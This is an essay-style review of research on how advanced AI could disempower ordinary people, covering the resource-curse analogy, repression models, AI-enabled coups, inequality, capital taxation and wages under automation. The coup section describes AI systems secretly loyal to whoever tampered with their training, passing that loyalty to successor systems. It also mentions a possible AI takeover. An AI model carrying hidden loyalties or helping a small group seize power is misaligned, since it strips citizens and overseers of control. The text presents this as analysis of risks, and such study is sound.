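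Some users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general. These riskier conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people giving feedback may have changed.

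These findings support the idea that companies could profit from AI that flatters people or takes over their decisions. They are much weaker evidence about who would control an economy or a state, because Sharma and colleagues measured whether people saw their situation accurately and acted on their own values, and people with no power can do both.

People may also stop checking advice that has usually been good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that an AI that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. Developers therefore can't show that the AI is safe just by checking before release that no single answer could do much harm. Trusting the advice does no harm if it stays good, but Davidson's argument then requires AI to remain truthful for decades while the people relying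 on it become less able to tell whether it is.

Subramanyam Sahoo describes a similar process in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). People delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are. They then lose the abilities they no longer use and find it harder and harder to resist.

### Whether people could take control back

People can delegate a decision without losing power over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A country that lets AI run its railways has not lost power in this sense if it can still replace the system.

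*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people would keep such means because they could still vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might be less of a deterrent to work for AI systems than for people, since an AI may have no interest in leisure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. People who lost their jobs might well try to interrupt it, and they would have the most power to do so early on, while employers and armies still needed many people.

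Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a country gave up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, it could fall behind countries that didn't. A law against replacing people might therefore last only if other powerful countries adopted it too.

Davidson finds the argument much more convincing if a small elite keeps its power. The few people who owned capital and controlled AI could let competition continue, and everyone else would lose influence without anyone planning it. Most people would then have as little say as in the paper's scenario, but there would still be human rulers, who could treat them well or badly.

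## The view that rulers will neglect people they no longer need

If a few people keep control of obedient AI, everyone else depends on how those few choose to treat them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the few to neglect everyone else. They think presidents and chief executives look after the public mainly because they gain from it, and that AI able to replace human workers would remove most of that gain. Their argument doesn't assume that these leaders are cruel.

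### From oil money to AI money

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations have reason to care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A government funded by taxes on workers collects more when those workers are healthy and educated, so it builds schools and roads and runs reliable courts. Companies behave similarly when they need scarce staff, and some in Silicon Valley have done their employees' laundry to stop them leaving for a rival.

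A rentier state gets most of its income from selling a resource such as oil. It needs pipelines, ports and enough people to run them, but better schools wouldn't bring in more oil. Economists speak of a resource curse because countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country is a poor test of the theory, since untapped minerals bring in no income, and the World Bank attributes much of the hardship there to war and authoritarian rule.

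Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in several steps. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the ones they have, and then lay off managers. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the company paid before, so competition pushes even reluctant bosses to switch. Wealthy people would also stop needing talented people. An investor with a billion dollars must now find brilliant researchers and persuade them to join, but could copy an AI researcher.

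Governments then get less of their revenue from taxing people's pay and more from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' revenue starts to resemble that of these two oil producers.

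Once workers bring in little tax, governments no longer recoup the cost of educating them, so they cut spending on education. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this may be true, but nobody in power would have a reason to fund the school. By the time people notice the neglect, they can't do much about it, because they have no work to withhold and no money to organise with. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

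Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one from oil. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the wells, the ministries and the army, but AI could do all of those jobs. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives even a selfish government some reason to develop other industries, while AI would keep improving.

All this gives rulers less reason to train people, but it doesn't follow that rulers would let them go hungry. A government with no use for more engineers might still want public order or admiration, or its leaders might care about their people. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, and oil states range from generous to brutal. Predicting how a ruler with AI would treat people requires a theory of why rulers ever treat their subjects well.

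### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

In a 1985 essay, the sociologist Charles Tilly compared the making of European states to a protection racket. Kings needed money and soldiers for their wars, and they took both by force where they could. But people hid grain, rioted and rebelled, which made coercion so expensive that rulers had to offer protection in return and accept limits on their power. On this account, Europeans gained many of their rights because their rulers wanted something from them and couldn't easily take it.

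The bargain was often violent. Tilly (1995) describes how revolutionary France had recently come to equate taking part in politics with military service. When the Republic called for a large levy of troops in March 1793, much of western France rose against it in what became known as the Vendée. The Republic crushed the revolt with enormous loss of life. The ability to refuse gave people bargaining power, but it didn't guarantee that they would win.

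Tilly also thought that many newer states had skipped the bargaining. Their rulers got weapons and training from foreign powers in exchange for commodities or an alliance, and so built armies that nobody at home could restrain. A ruler who could buy an army of machines would be in much the same position, and would not have to pay human soldiers.

Weapons have partly determined how many people a ruler has to bargain with. In an example Drago and Laine take from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Autonomous weapons could shift power back to a few people.

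The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith helped develop a more general theory of whom rulers serve. A leader stays in office by keeping the loyalty of a winning coalition, the group whose support is enough to hold power. In a dictatorship this may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and businessmen, while in a democracy it is a large share of the voters. The leader rewards the coalition and doesn't need to reward anyone else.

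Suppose a ruler can spend $1 billion on either cash for supporters or a clean water system worth $500 a year to each person it serves. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, cash gives each of them $1 million, so the ruler doesn't build the water system. If the ruler needs five million supporters, cash gives each only $200, and the water system is the better way to keep them loyal. People whose support the ruler doesn't need then get clean water too, because the pipes run past their houses.

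AI could shrink the coalition by replacing the officers, tax collectors and policemen whose loyalty a dictator now has to buy. If the theory is right, public services would then get worse. But a ruler with fewer people to pay off would also have more money left over. The theory is mainly about what rulers must do to stay in power, so it is a much weaker guide to how they would spend that money.

### Buying people off or holding them down

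Rulers who fear their people can share some wealth with them, use force, mislead them, or combine these methods. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a review of research on how authoritarian governments last, finds that many now prefer propaganda and censorship to open repression because manipulating information is cheaper.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, work out when a government that serves only the owners of capital would choose to share and when it would use force. Workers in their model can revolt and seize the capital. Each worker joins only if enough others seem likely to, and has more reason to try when wages are low compared with what there is to seize. The chance that the regime survives is

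(1/β) × (labour share / capital share)

where β measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If β is 2 and workers receive 60% of national income, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 40%, the chance falls to 33%.

Each company automates without considering that automation makes a revolt more likely, so owners as a group would like to slow it down. Some rulers have done this. When an engineer offered the Roman emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns, Vespasian is supposed to have rewarded him but refused to use the invention, saying "you must let me feed my poor commons".

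A government in the model can avoid this sacrifice by taxing the owners to fund public services, which rebels would lose. But the more it automates, the more it has to spend to keep workers from revolting. Repression costs the same share of output however much of the work machines do. So as capital accumulates, repression becomes the better choice for the owners, unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak enough that modest services can prevent one. Letting companies invent new jobs for people doesn't change the point at which the government switches to force.

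Under democracy, workers in the model vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Once there is enough capital, the owners prefer a coup if that tax rate exceeds

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − *R*)

where *R* is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If *R* is 10% and χ is 5%, the owners put up with taxes of up to 14.5%. If surveillance and armed drones reduced *R* to 2% and χ to 1%, they would put up with only about 3%.

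These thresholds are far below what rich democracies collect now, which would be alarming if the model were complete. But it assumes that owners act together and care only about their income, and in practice they disagree. In an open letter for the 2025 Davos summit, 100 millionaires described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". Governments have also responded differently to similar unrest. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when Mexican miners feared losing their jobs to machines, the state repressed them, while the American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate the miners.

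The model also conflicts with research that Drago and Laine cite on the Gulf monarchies, where a credible threat of revolt led autocrats to build welfare states. In the model, a stronger threat makes repression more attractive, because buying people off would cost too much. Drago and Laine doubt that the Gulf's experience would be repeated, because a ruler who gave in could change course later, and one with advanced AI could detect nearly every plot in advance. If revolt became hopeless, rulers could ignore the public, with no need to buy people off and little need for open violence.

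### Why a coup now needs so many people

In both theories, ordinary people lose their importance over years. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the paper in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

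Today, nobody can take over a country alone. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out the new government's orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn others. Many will wait to see whether the coup is succeeding, so a few early refusals can make it fail. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many soldiers were visibly reluctant, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

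Soldiers have often fired on crowds when ordered to, so the chance that they will refuse isn't a dependable safeguard. But leaders can't be sure beforehand that soldiers will obey, and that uncertainty has probably deterred some attempts to seize power. The risk of refusal also protects people after a successful coup, because the new ruler has to keep soldiers and officials reasonably content.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this safeguard. In the most straightforward, the head of a state or an AI company uses AI systems that obey them personally to replace people who might refuse orders. This could begin as an ordinary efficiency measure. The absence of anyone to object would matter only later, when the leader gave an illegal order.

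AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve an army or a ministry but secretly favour whoever had tampered with its training. If it helped to design the next generation of systems, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and officials unaware of the tampering might install them throughout the government.

A few people might have sole access to the strongest AI systems for a time. If AI research sped up sharply, executives or officials at the leading project could have AI that does the work of millions of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers before anyone else had anything comparable. Parliaments and courts would then be trying to restrain people who could use that AI to outthink them.

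A coup of this kind depends on the reliability of the AI that carries it out. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states would struggle to control AI. Laws guide people by threatening punishment, and strong states also depend on loyalty, honour and sacrifice, but none of these would necessarily influence a machine. The paper adds that automation would leave such states with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The difficulty of controlling AI casts doubt on whether a plotter would stay in charge, but that hardly helps everyone else, because the alternative may be an AI takeover. The increase in disaffected citizens matters only if they can still threaten an armed state.

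Hadshar has since put more weight on slower routes. In December 2025 she told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could become concentrated gradually, without anyone deliberately seizing it, and that this might be as dangerous as a coup. Gradual concentration and a coup can also combine, as Duvenaud expects, because a president who no longer depends on workers' taxes would find it easier to govern without their votes.

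Some of the people who might hold such power share the worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the power that humanity is about to receive as "almost unimaginable" and doubts that its political systems are mature enough to use it. The Decoder reports that he lists four tools autocracies could use to oppress people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. He thinks democracies may need some of these for defence, but he rules out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens.

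He also warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would buy. According to Fortune (2026), he has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has become concentrated in the industry, and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That may well be sincere, but citizens who rely on a powerful man's promise can't make him keep it, which is the position Sparrow objects to.

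### From a richer Norway to a police state

Without deliberate reform, the best outcome Drago and Laine foresee resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone receives income from AI and lives very comfortably, but hardly anyone can improve their social position. A talented child from a poor family can't do anything that a machine doesn't do better, so the families who were wealthy when AI replaced labour remain at the top of society. Drago and Laine imagine someone explaining that an acquaintance is powerful because his uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse version, AI trillionaires become a hereditary aristocracy with almost unlimited power, and persuasive AI helps get everyone else to accept it.

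People in countries without AI companies could be poor even if citizens of countries with them lived comfortably. Governments that pay their own citizens an income would have little reason to pay foreigners, and they would have less reason to admit immigrants once they no longer needed foreign workers.

Under neglect, the state stops repairing the clinic and closes the school, while companies bid for the land and electricity, though nobody sets out to harm people. Those without savings live on charity or on what they can grow and trade among themselves, and some die. They might keep the right to complain, since complaints wouldn't threaten the ruler. Under repression, people might have no privacy and no safe way to protest but eat better than under neglect, because a government that expects unrest has a reason to provide food as well as guards.

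Living conditions after a coup would depend heavily on when it happened. A ruler who seized power while machines still couldn't do most jobs would need doctors, builders and miners, and would have the same reason to keep them healthy and productive as the patient AI in Thompson's model. Most people might keep working for similar pay and notice mainly that elections had stopped. They would be at risk materially later, when machines could do their work and they no longer had a vote to protect them. A coup that met serious resistance could be much worse from the start, because it could turn into a civil war.

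Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to limit how much a ruler could share. A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no rivals and could be more generous. They still reject a single world ruler as a solution, because people have often sought power for good reasons and then used it for themselves. Even if the first ruler kept every promise, everyone's food, housing and freedom would depend on who came next.

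## The view that growth will make even a small share a good living

Rulers with little reason to provide for people might still do so if it took almost none of what the economy produced, and optimists expect AI to make the economy large enough for this. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and 60 go to people without large fortunes, as wages, pensions and returns on small savings. If output grows a hundredfold and these people's share falls from 60% to 1%, they get 100 units out of 10,000, which is two thirds more than before.

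Inequality can grow enormously without making people poor. Much of the argument about growth after superintelligence is confusing because one side is talking about inequality and the other about poverty.

### What the example takes for granted

The example leaves out how long the change takes. Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that some people in Silicon Valley expect AI to raise growth to 20–30% a year. Output would then grow a hundredfold in about 18 to 25 years, compared with 156 years at 3%. But people's share might fall faster than output grew. At 20% a year, output would be about six times as large after a decade. If people's share had already fallen to 1% by then, their income would be about a tenth of what it had been and would take about 12 more years to recover.

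The example also assumes that companies don't outbid people for necessities, which is the danger Duvenaud sees in a very large machine economy. If a family now spends 40% of its income on housing, energy and food, and its income grows by two thirds, it can keep up its old standard of living only if the prices of those necessities stay below about 2.7 times their current level, relative to other prices.

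Land is the hardest case, because companies can build more solar panels and chips but can hardly make more land. About 5% of the world's income now goes to the owners of natural resources, according to the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). If landowners kept the same share of an economy a hundred times larger, rents would rise about a hundredfold, while the people in the example would have only two thirds more to spend.

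They might still find somewhere to live. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so a quarter of an acre would cost $23,000 at a hundred times that price. Food could be a bigger problem, because the world now farms roughly one and a half acres per person, which would cost nearly $140,000 at the higher price. People would need to get their food from much less land, perhaps by growing it in laboratories.

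The example also gives only a total. If most of the 1% is returns on savings, someone with no savings and no job gets nothing, however large the economy is.

The usual answer is a small tax. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. Shared equally in the United States, that would be more than $80,000 a year per person. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks a very small tax would be enough to give everyone now alive more material wealth than we can imagine, provided humans stay in control and can collect it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity might be enough. But someone would still have to transfer the money, and Zvi rejects the idea that competition alone would be enough to support everyone, because falling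 prices don't help a person who has no income.

### Paying for the human touch

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks people would go on earning. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he first argues that if AI can do every job, it can do every job for everyone. People would then have all the food, clothes and services they wanted, and it would hardly matter who owned the robots.

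He also points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over the farm work, food became far cheaper, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. His own job is one of them, since podcasts didn't exist thirty years ago.

The history of farming gives Thompson's case little support by itself, because people who left the farms found work that machines couldn't do, and superintelligent machines could do the new jobs too. His case therefore depends on his other claim, that people want other people. He expects nearly everyone to prefer human lovers to robots, which would preserve courtship and the many things people buy and make to impress each other. He also thinks that plentiful good AI art will make human art more valuable. He is encouraging his daughter to become an artist, though he admits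 he is also working hard to build up capital for her.

Trammell, one of the two authors Thompson was criticising, thinks most economic models underrate this argument. In Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he imagines people whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and *L* is the amount of human work they enjoy, such as live music. These people don't care much about human work. Machines can give them up to ten units of satisfaction, and human performers can add at most one.

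But *K* grows as machines multiply, while *L* stays at, say, 1. Each extra machine-made good is worth less to people, so its price falls. When *K* is 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human work. When *K* is 5, they spend 52%, and when it is 10, they spend 99%. Almost all income would then go to workers, even though machines could do all the work that doesn't require being human.

Trammell doubts that this will happen. Many other things would stay scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and anything under patent. Some people would always want more of certain things that machines can supply, such as extra years of life. Armies and advertisers would keep spending to match their rivals. Spending on any of these could grow so much that human work still received almost nothing. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in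 that sector make up less than 0.6%.

Time is probably the biggest obstacle. A concert takes up an evening, and the better the alternatives, the more a person gives up by going. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, and he thinks people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even for free. This matters more if a few people have most of the money, because they have no more time to spend than anyone else.

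Human work might also keep a large share of income only because a few star performers earned enormous sums. Thompson could then be right about what people want, and most people would still earn very little from their work. How much people are paid is a separate question from what share of income goes to human work, because a small share of a huge economy can be good pay.

### Why fortunes would grow apart

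Trammell and Patel take their argument from the economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until a war or a wasteful heir reduces it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when each extra machine earned its owner less than the one before and made workers more valuable, as an extra oven makes a baker more valuable. Once machines no longer needed workers, returns would stay high as capital accumulated, and workers' share of income would fall towards zero.

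Most people would start this period with very little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it is probably well over 0.9:

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock they own |
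|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually the home they live in. Trammell and Patel think such homes are almost the worst kind of capital to own when AI takes over, since a modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Its owner would still have somewhere to live, but would earn no income from it.

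If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people would probably save at different rates. Suppose two people each invest $10,000 at 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the return while the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first has about $39 million and the second about $1.2 million.

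The two started equal, and one now has 33 times as much as the other, but neither is poor. A third person who started with no savings and no wages still has nothing. Someone who spent their savings in the first year would also have nothing, because without wages they could not save again.

Large investors would also have better opportunities. New companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and the share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in recent years. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise partly to the growing value of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. They accept that AI could help small investors by pooling their savings or judging companies more cheaply, but they doubt that the poor would ever earn higher returns than the rich.

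Stratechery treats this as a worry about envy. Thompson thinks people's happiness depends on how they compare themselves with others, and that technology has made them feel worse off by showing them how the rich live. But he argues that if people are still envious after superintelligence, they will also still want others to admire and desire them, which would give them work to do.

Patel objects to the inequality itself. Zvi reports that Patel thinks it would be hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else could make $10 million a year. Zvi would gladly accept that bargain if he could enjoy the money in peace. He thinks a better reason to fear extreme wealth is that the rich can turn it into political power. People on $10 million a year might then have no say in how long the payments lasted.

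Zvi also finds the whole scenario implausible, because it assumes that humans rather than AI systems would own the capital and that today's property rights would survive. Thompson, too, doubts that those rights would survive. If they are right, owning shares might not protect ordinary people, even those who bought early.

### Whether workers' share would really vanish

The labour share could fall a long way without reaching zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to replace workers and that the capital share will rise, perhaps from 30% to 70%. He says it would reach 100% only if one of two extreme conditions held.

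One is that machines and people become perfectly interchangeable, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. The other is that capital keeps growing forever and far exceeds whatever workers earn. Owners will keep adding machines only while the machines earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward people for saving. AI equipment loses value quickly because newer equipment makes it obsolete. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn at least 33% a year, however many machines there already are. A shortage of land or energy could be enough to stop capital growing.

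According to Albrecht, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached much the same conclusion. Both think the outcome Trammell and Patel describe follows only if several conditions hold exactly.

Zvi replies that Albrecht misses the point, since Trammell and Patel's essay asks what happens once machines have already replaced workers. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel explained that by full automation they mean that capital is abundant and machines can supply everything people value, or close substitutes for it. People might still work and even earn very high wages. They also expect interest rates many times higher than 5%, which would keep owners investing for a long time. That doesn't show the rates would stay high for ever, as Albrecht's second condition requires.

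Even in a much larger economy, ordinary people's incomes would depend heavily on the size of the labour share. If the share stopped at 20% in an economy a hundred times larger, workers would earn about 33 times as much as they do now. At 1%, they would earn two thirds more, and at zero they would depend on savings or transfers. Albrecht's argument is therefore reassuring about incomes if growth is fast, but less so about inequality, because owners would receive 80% of all income even with a labour share of 20%.

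### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht thinks such a tax would hurt the workers it is meant to help, at least while they still earn wages.

His reason is that whoever can most easily avoid a tax tends not to bear it. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% after tax. Without a tax, companies install every machine that earns at least 5%. If the government takes half of the return, savers will pay only for machines that earn at least 10%. Companies then install fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and wages fall, while the remaining savers still get 5%.

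This effect gets worse the more easily machines can replace workers, because companies then give up more machines when machines become more expensive. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. Albrecht concludes that Trammell and Patel can't assume both that capital will grow explosively and that it will be easy to tax, because the conditions that would cause such growth would also make capital hard to tax.

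Trammell and Patel had already accepted that the tax would do more damage than it does today once machines can build machines, because less saving would then mean slower growth every year. They thought it would be worth it anyway. In January 2026 they added a reply to economists who preferred to tax spending. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in the simplest model of such an economy. But capital would still end up in very few hands, and those few might have enormous political power. Trammell and Patel therefore want people's tax bills to rise faster than their wealth.

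Both sides could be right at different times. People who own no capital would lose wages but might gain from how the government spent the revenue, and the net effect depends on the share of income paid as wages. Suppose a tax shrinks the economy from 100 units to 80, and the government collects a tenth of that and gives it all to workers. If wages are 60% of income, workers' total falls from 60 units to 56 (48 in wages and 8 from the tax). If wages are only 10%, it rises from 10 to 16. Workers break even when wages are 40% of income.

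With these invented figures, the tax would make American workers poorer if the government introduced it now, and richer once AI had taken over most of their work. Economists don't know how much the tax would shrink the economy. But the example suggests that the best time for a capital tax depends on how far the labour share has fallen, which nobody can predict well.

### Whether voters could claim a share

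Voters might also have a say in how much owners share. Trammell and Patel think that as long as democracy lasts, full automation should make redistribution easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start companies. That reason would disappear once machines did the work. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less fair than high pay, so they might be more willing to tax it. Thompson likewise expects ideas about property to change considerably as goods become abundant.

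Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value much. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They see no law of nature that would stop such payments from continuing indefinitely. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the substantial welfare systems in Western countries could support people whose wages were too low to live on.

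State payments to pensioners are evidence against the claim that states abandon anyone who isn't productive. But the people who fund these payments are mostly workers who expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote in large numbers. So the payments are weaker evidence of how a state would treat people if neither workers nor voters mattered much to those in power.

Krier thinks predictions about a world with superintelligence rest on so many assumptions that they seldom justify drastic measures today, and that societies can only improve things step by step, without seeing far ahead. He expects people and AI to work side by side for perhaps 10 to 20 years, which would give governments some time to see what is happening. Going step by step seems sensible for taxes that would do harm if they came too early, but it works less well if voters lose their influence during those years, as Drago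 and Laine expect.

Governments might also find owners harder to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. A country that attracted enough of them could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and would have little to fear from sanctions.

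### Countries that own little capital

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had plenty of workers who could produce far more with modern equipment, so they grew rapidly by importing it and learning to use it. If machines could do the work by themselves, companies would gain little from building where wages are low. Trammell and Patel therefore expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with.

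Natural resources would help only some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states, for example, because of the oil there. But if resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, they couldn't make most poor countries rich, even if those countries owned all the resources within their borders, which they often don't. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources, for example.

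If poor countries stopped catching up with rich ones, that would not by itself make anyone poorer. Suppose a poor country has a fiftieth of a rich country's income per person, and both grow a hundredfold. People in the poor country would then be twice as rich as people in the rich country are now. But some countries might not take part in that growth. A country that earns its income by sewing clothes or answering calls for foreign customers could lose that income before it had built up much capital of its own.

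In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Reed, 2026), Leicht predicts that most countries without their own leading AI models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. The European Training Foundation, an EU agency, warns that many countries near the EU have weaker digital infrastructure and fewer skilled workers, and that AI could trap their people in insecure, badly paid work.

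A small tax would also be much harder to share across borders. A worldwide tax of 1% on an economy a hundred times larger would provide about $14,000 a year for every person on Earth, but there is no world government to collect it. The closest thing today is foreign aid, which came to a little over $200 billion in 2024. If aid grew a hundredfold along with the economy, it would provide about $3,000 a year for each of the nearly seven billion people outside the rich countries. That would be enough to end the worst poverty if necessities stayed affordable, but donor countries could cut it at any time.

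## Whether human work will still pay enough to live on

People would depend much less on taxpayers and donors if they could still earn a living. Economists usually assume that employers in a competitive market pay for an hour of work about what one more hour adds to output. To work out how much that is, they use a production function, a formula for what an economy can make with the machines and people it has. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use a standard one:

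*Y* = *A* [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software) and *L* is hours of human work. *A* is general productivity, so if it doubles, the same machines and people make twice as much. α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the work capital does. ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a higher ρ means that machines can replace people more easily. The wage *w* is the extra output from one more hour of work:

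*w* = (1 − α) *A*^ρ (*Y*/*L*)^(1 − ρ)

The labour share is *wL*/*Y*. Suppose it starts at 60%, and capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
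| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | unchanged | 1.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income collapses but their pay more than quadruples. In this formula, adding machines either raises wages or leaves them unchanged. Anyone who predicts that wages will fall therefore needs a further reason, such as machines taking over new tasks or a shortage of something nobody can make more of.

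Autor and Kausik estimate that the elasticity in the United States was 0.92 between 1954 and 2019. The American labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, but they calculate that the share's long decline raised wages, accounting for about 16% of real wage growth since 1954. They expect further automation to raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Their argument assumes that the share falls because companies find better ways to make things, not because companies gain power over their customers or staff, which would lower wages.

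Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that AI raises wages, in a model where AI replaces people in some tasks but makes workers more valuable overall. In this model, AI lowers wages only if it can substitute for labour much more easily than the usual estimates imply. But those estimates come from decades in which no machine could do everything a worker did, so they are weak evidence about machines that can.

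### When a machine can do the whole job

If a machine can do an hour of human work just as well for $2, no employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour for that work. If the machine's cost falls to $0.50 an hour, the wage falls too, and someone who works ten hours a day earns $5 instead of $20. A surge in orders wouldn't raise the wage, because employers could fill them with more machines at $0.50 an hour. A minimum wage of $7 wouldn't help either, because employers would then hire nobody.

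Whether a person can live on $5 a day depends on prices. If machines make everything and the cost of a day's necessities falls from $10 to $2.50, the worker is as well off as before. But producing necessities also takes land and energy, which the machines use too. If necessities still cost $10 a day, the worker goes hungry. Economists who model full automation disagree in large part because they make different assumptions about which inputs will stay scarce.

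### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains how automation could help workers for a long time and then suddenly hurt them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The paper divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In this model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing, then move on to those that need more.

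An economy needs all kinds of tasks, so the ones machines can't do hold everything else back. As machines take over the rest, people concentrate on these remaining tasks, and their work becomes more valuable. Eventually too many people are competing for too few tasks. Workers lose their scarcity value once the automated share of tasks, Φ, reaches

Φ = (*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

With ten units of capital per worker, that happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which has this much capital and tasks that are very poor substitutes for each other, the wage rises to almost seven times its original level by the time machines do about 82% of tasks. It then falls back to its original level while people still do the last 9% of tasks.

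The threshold doesn't depend on how well one task can substitute for another, so even an economy with a low elasticity today, like the one Autor and Kausik measure, could reach it.

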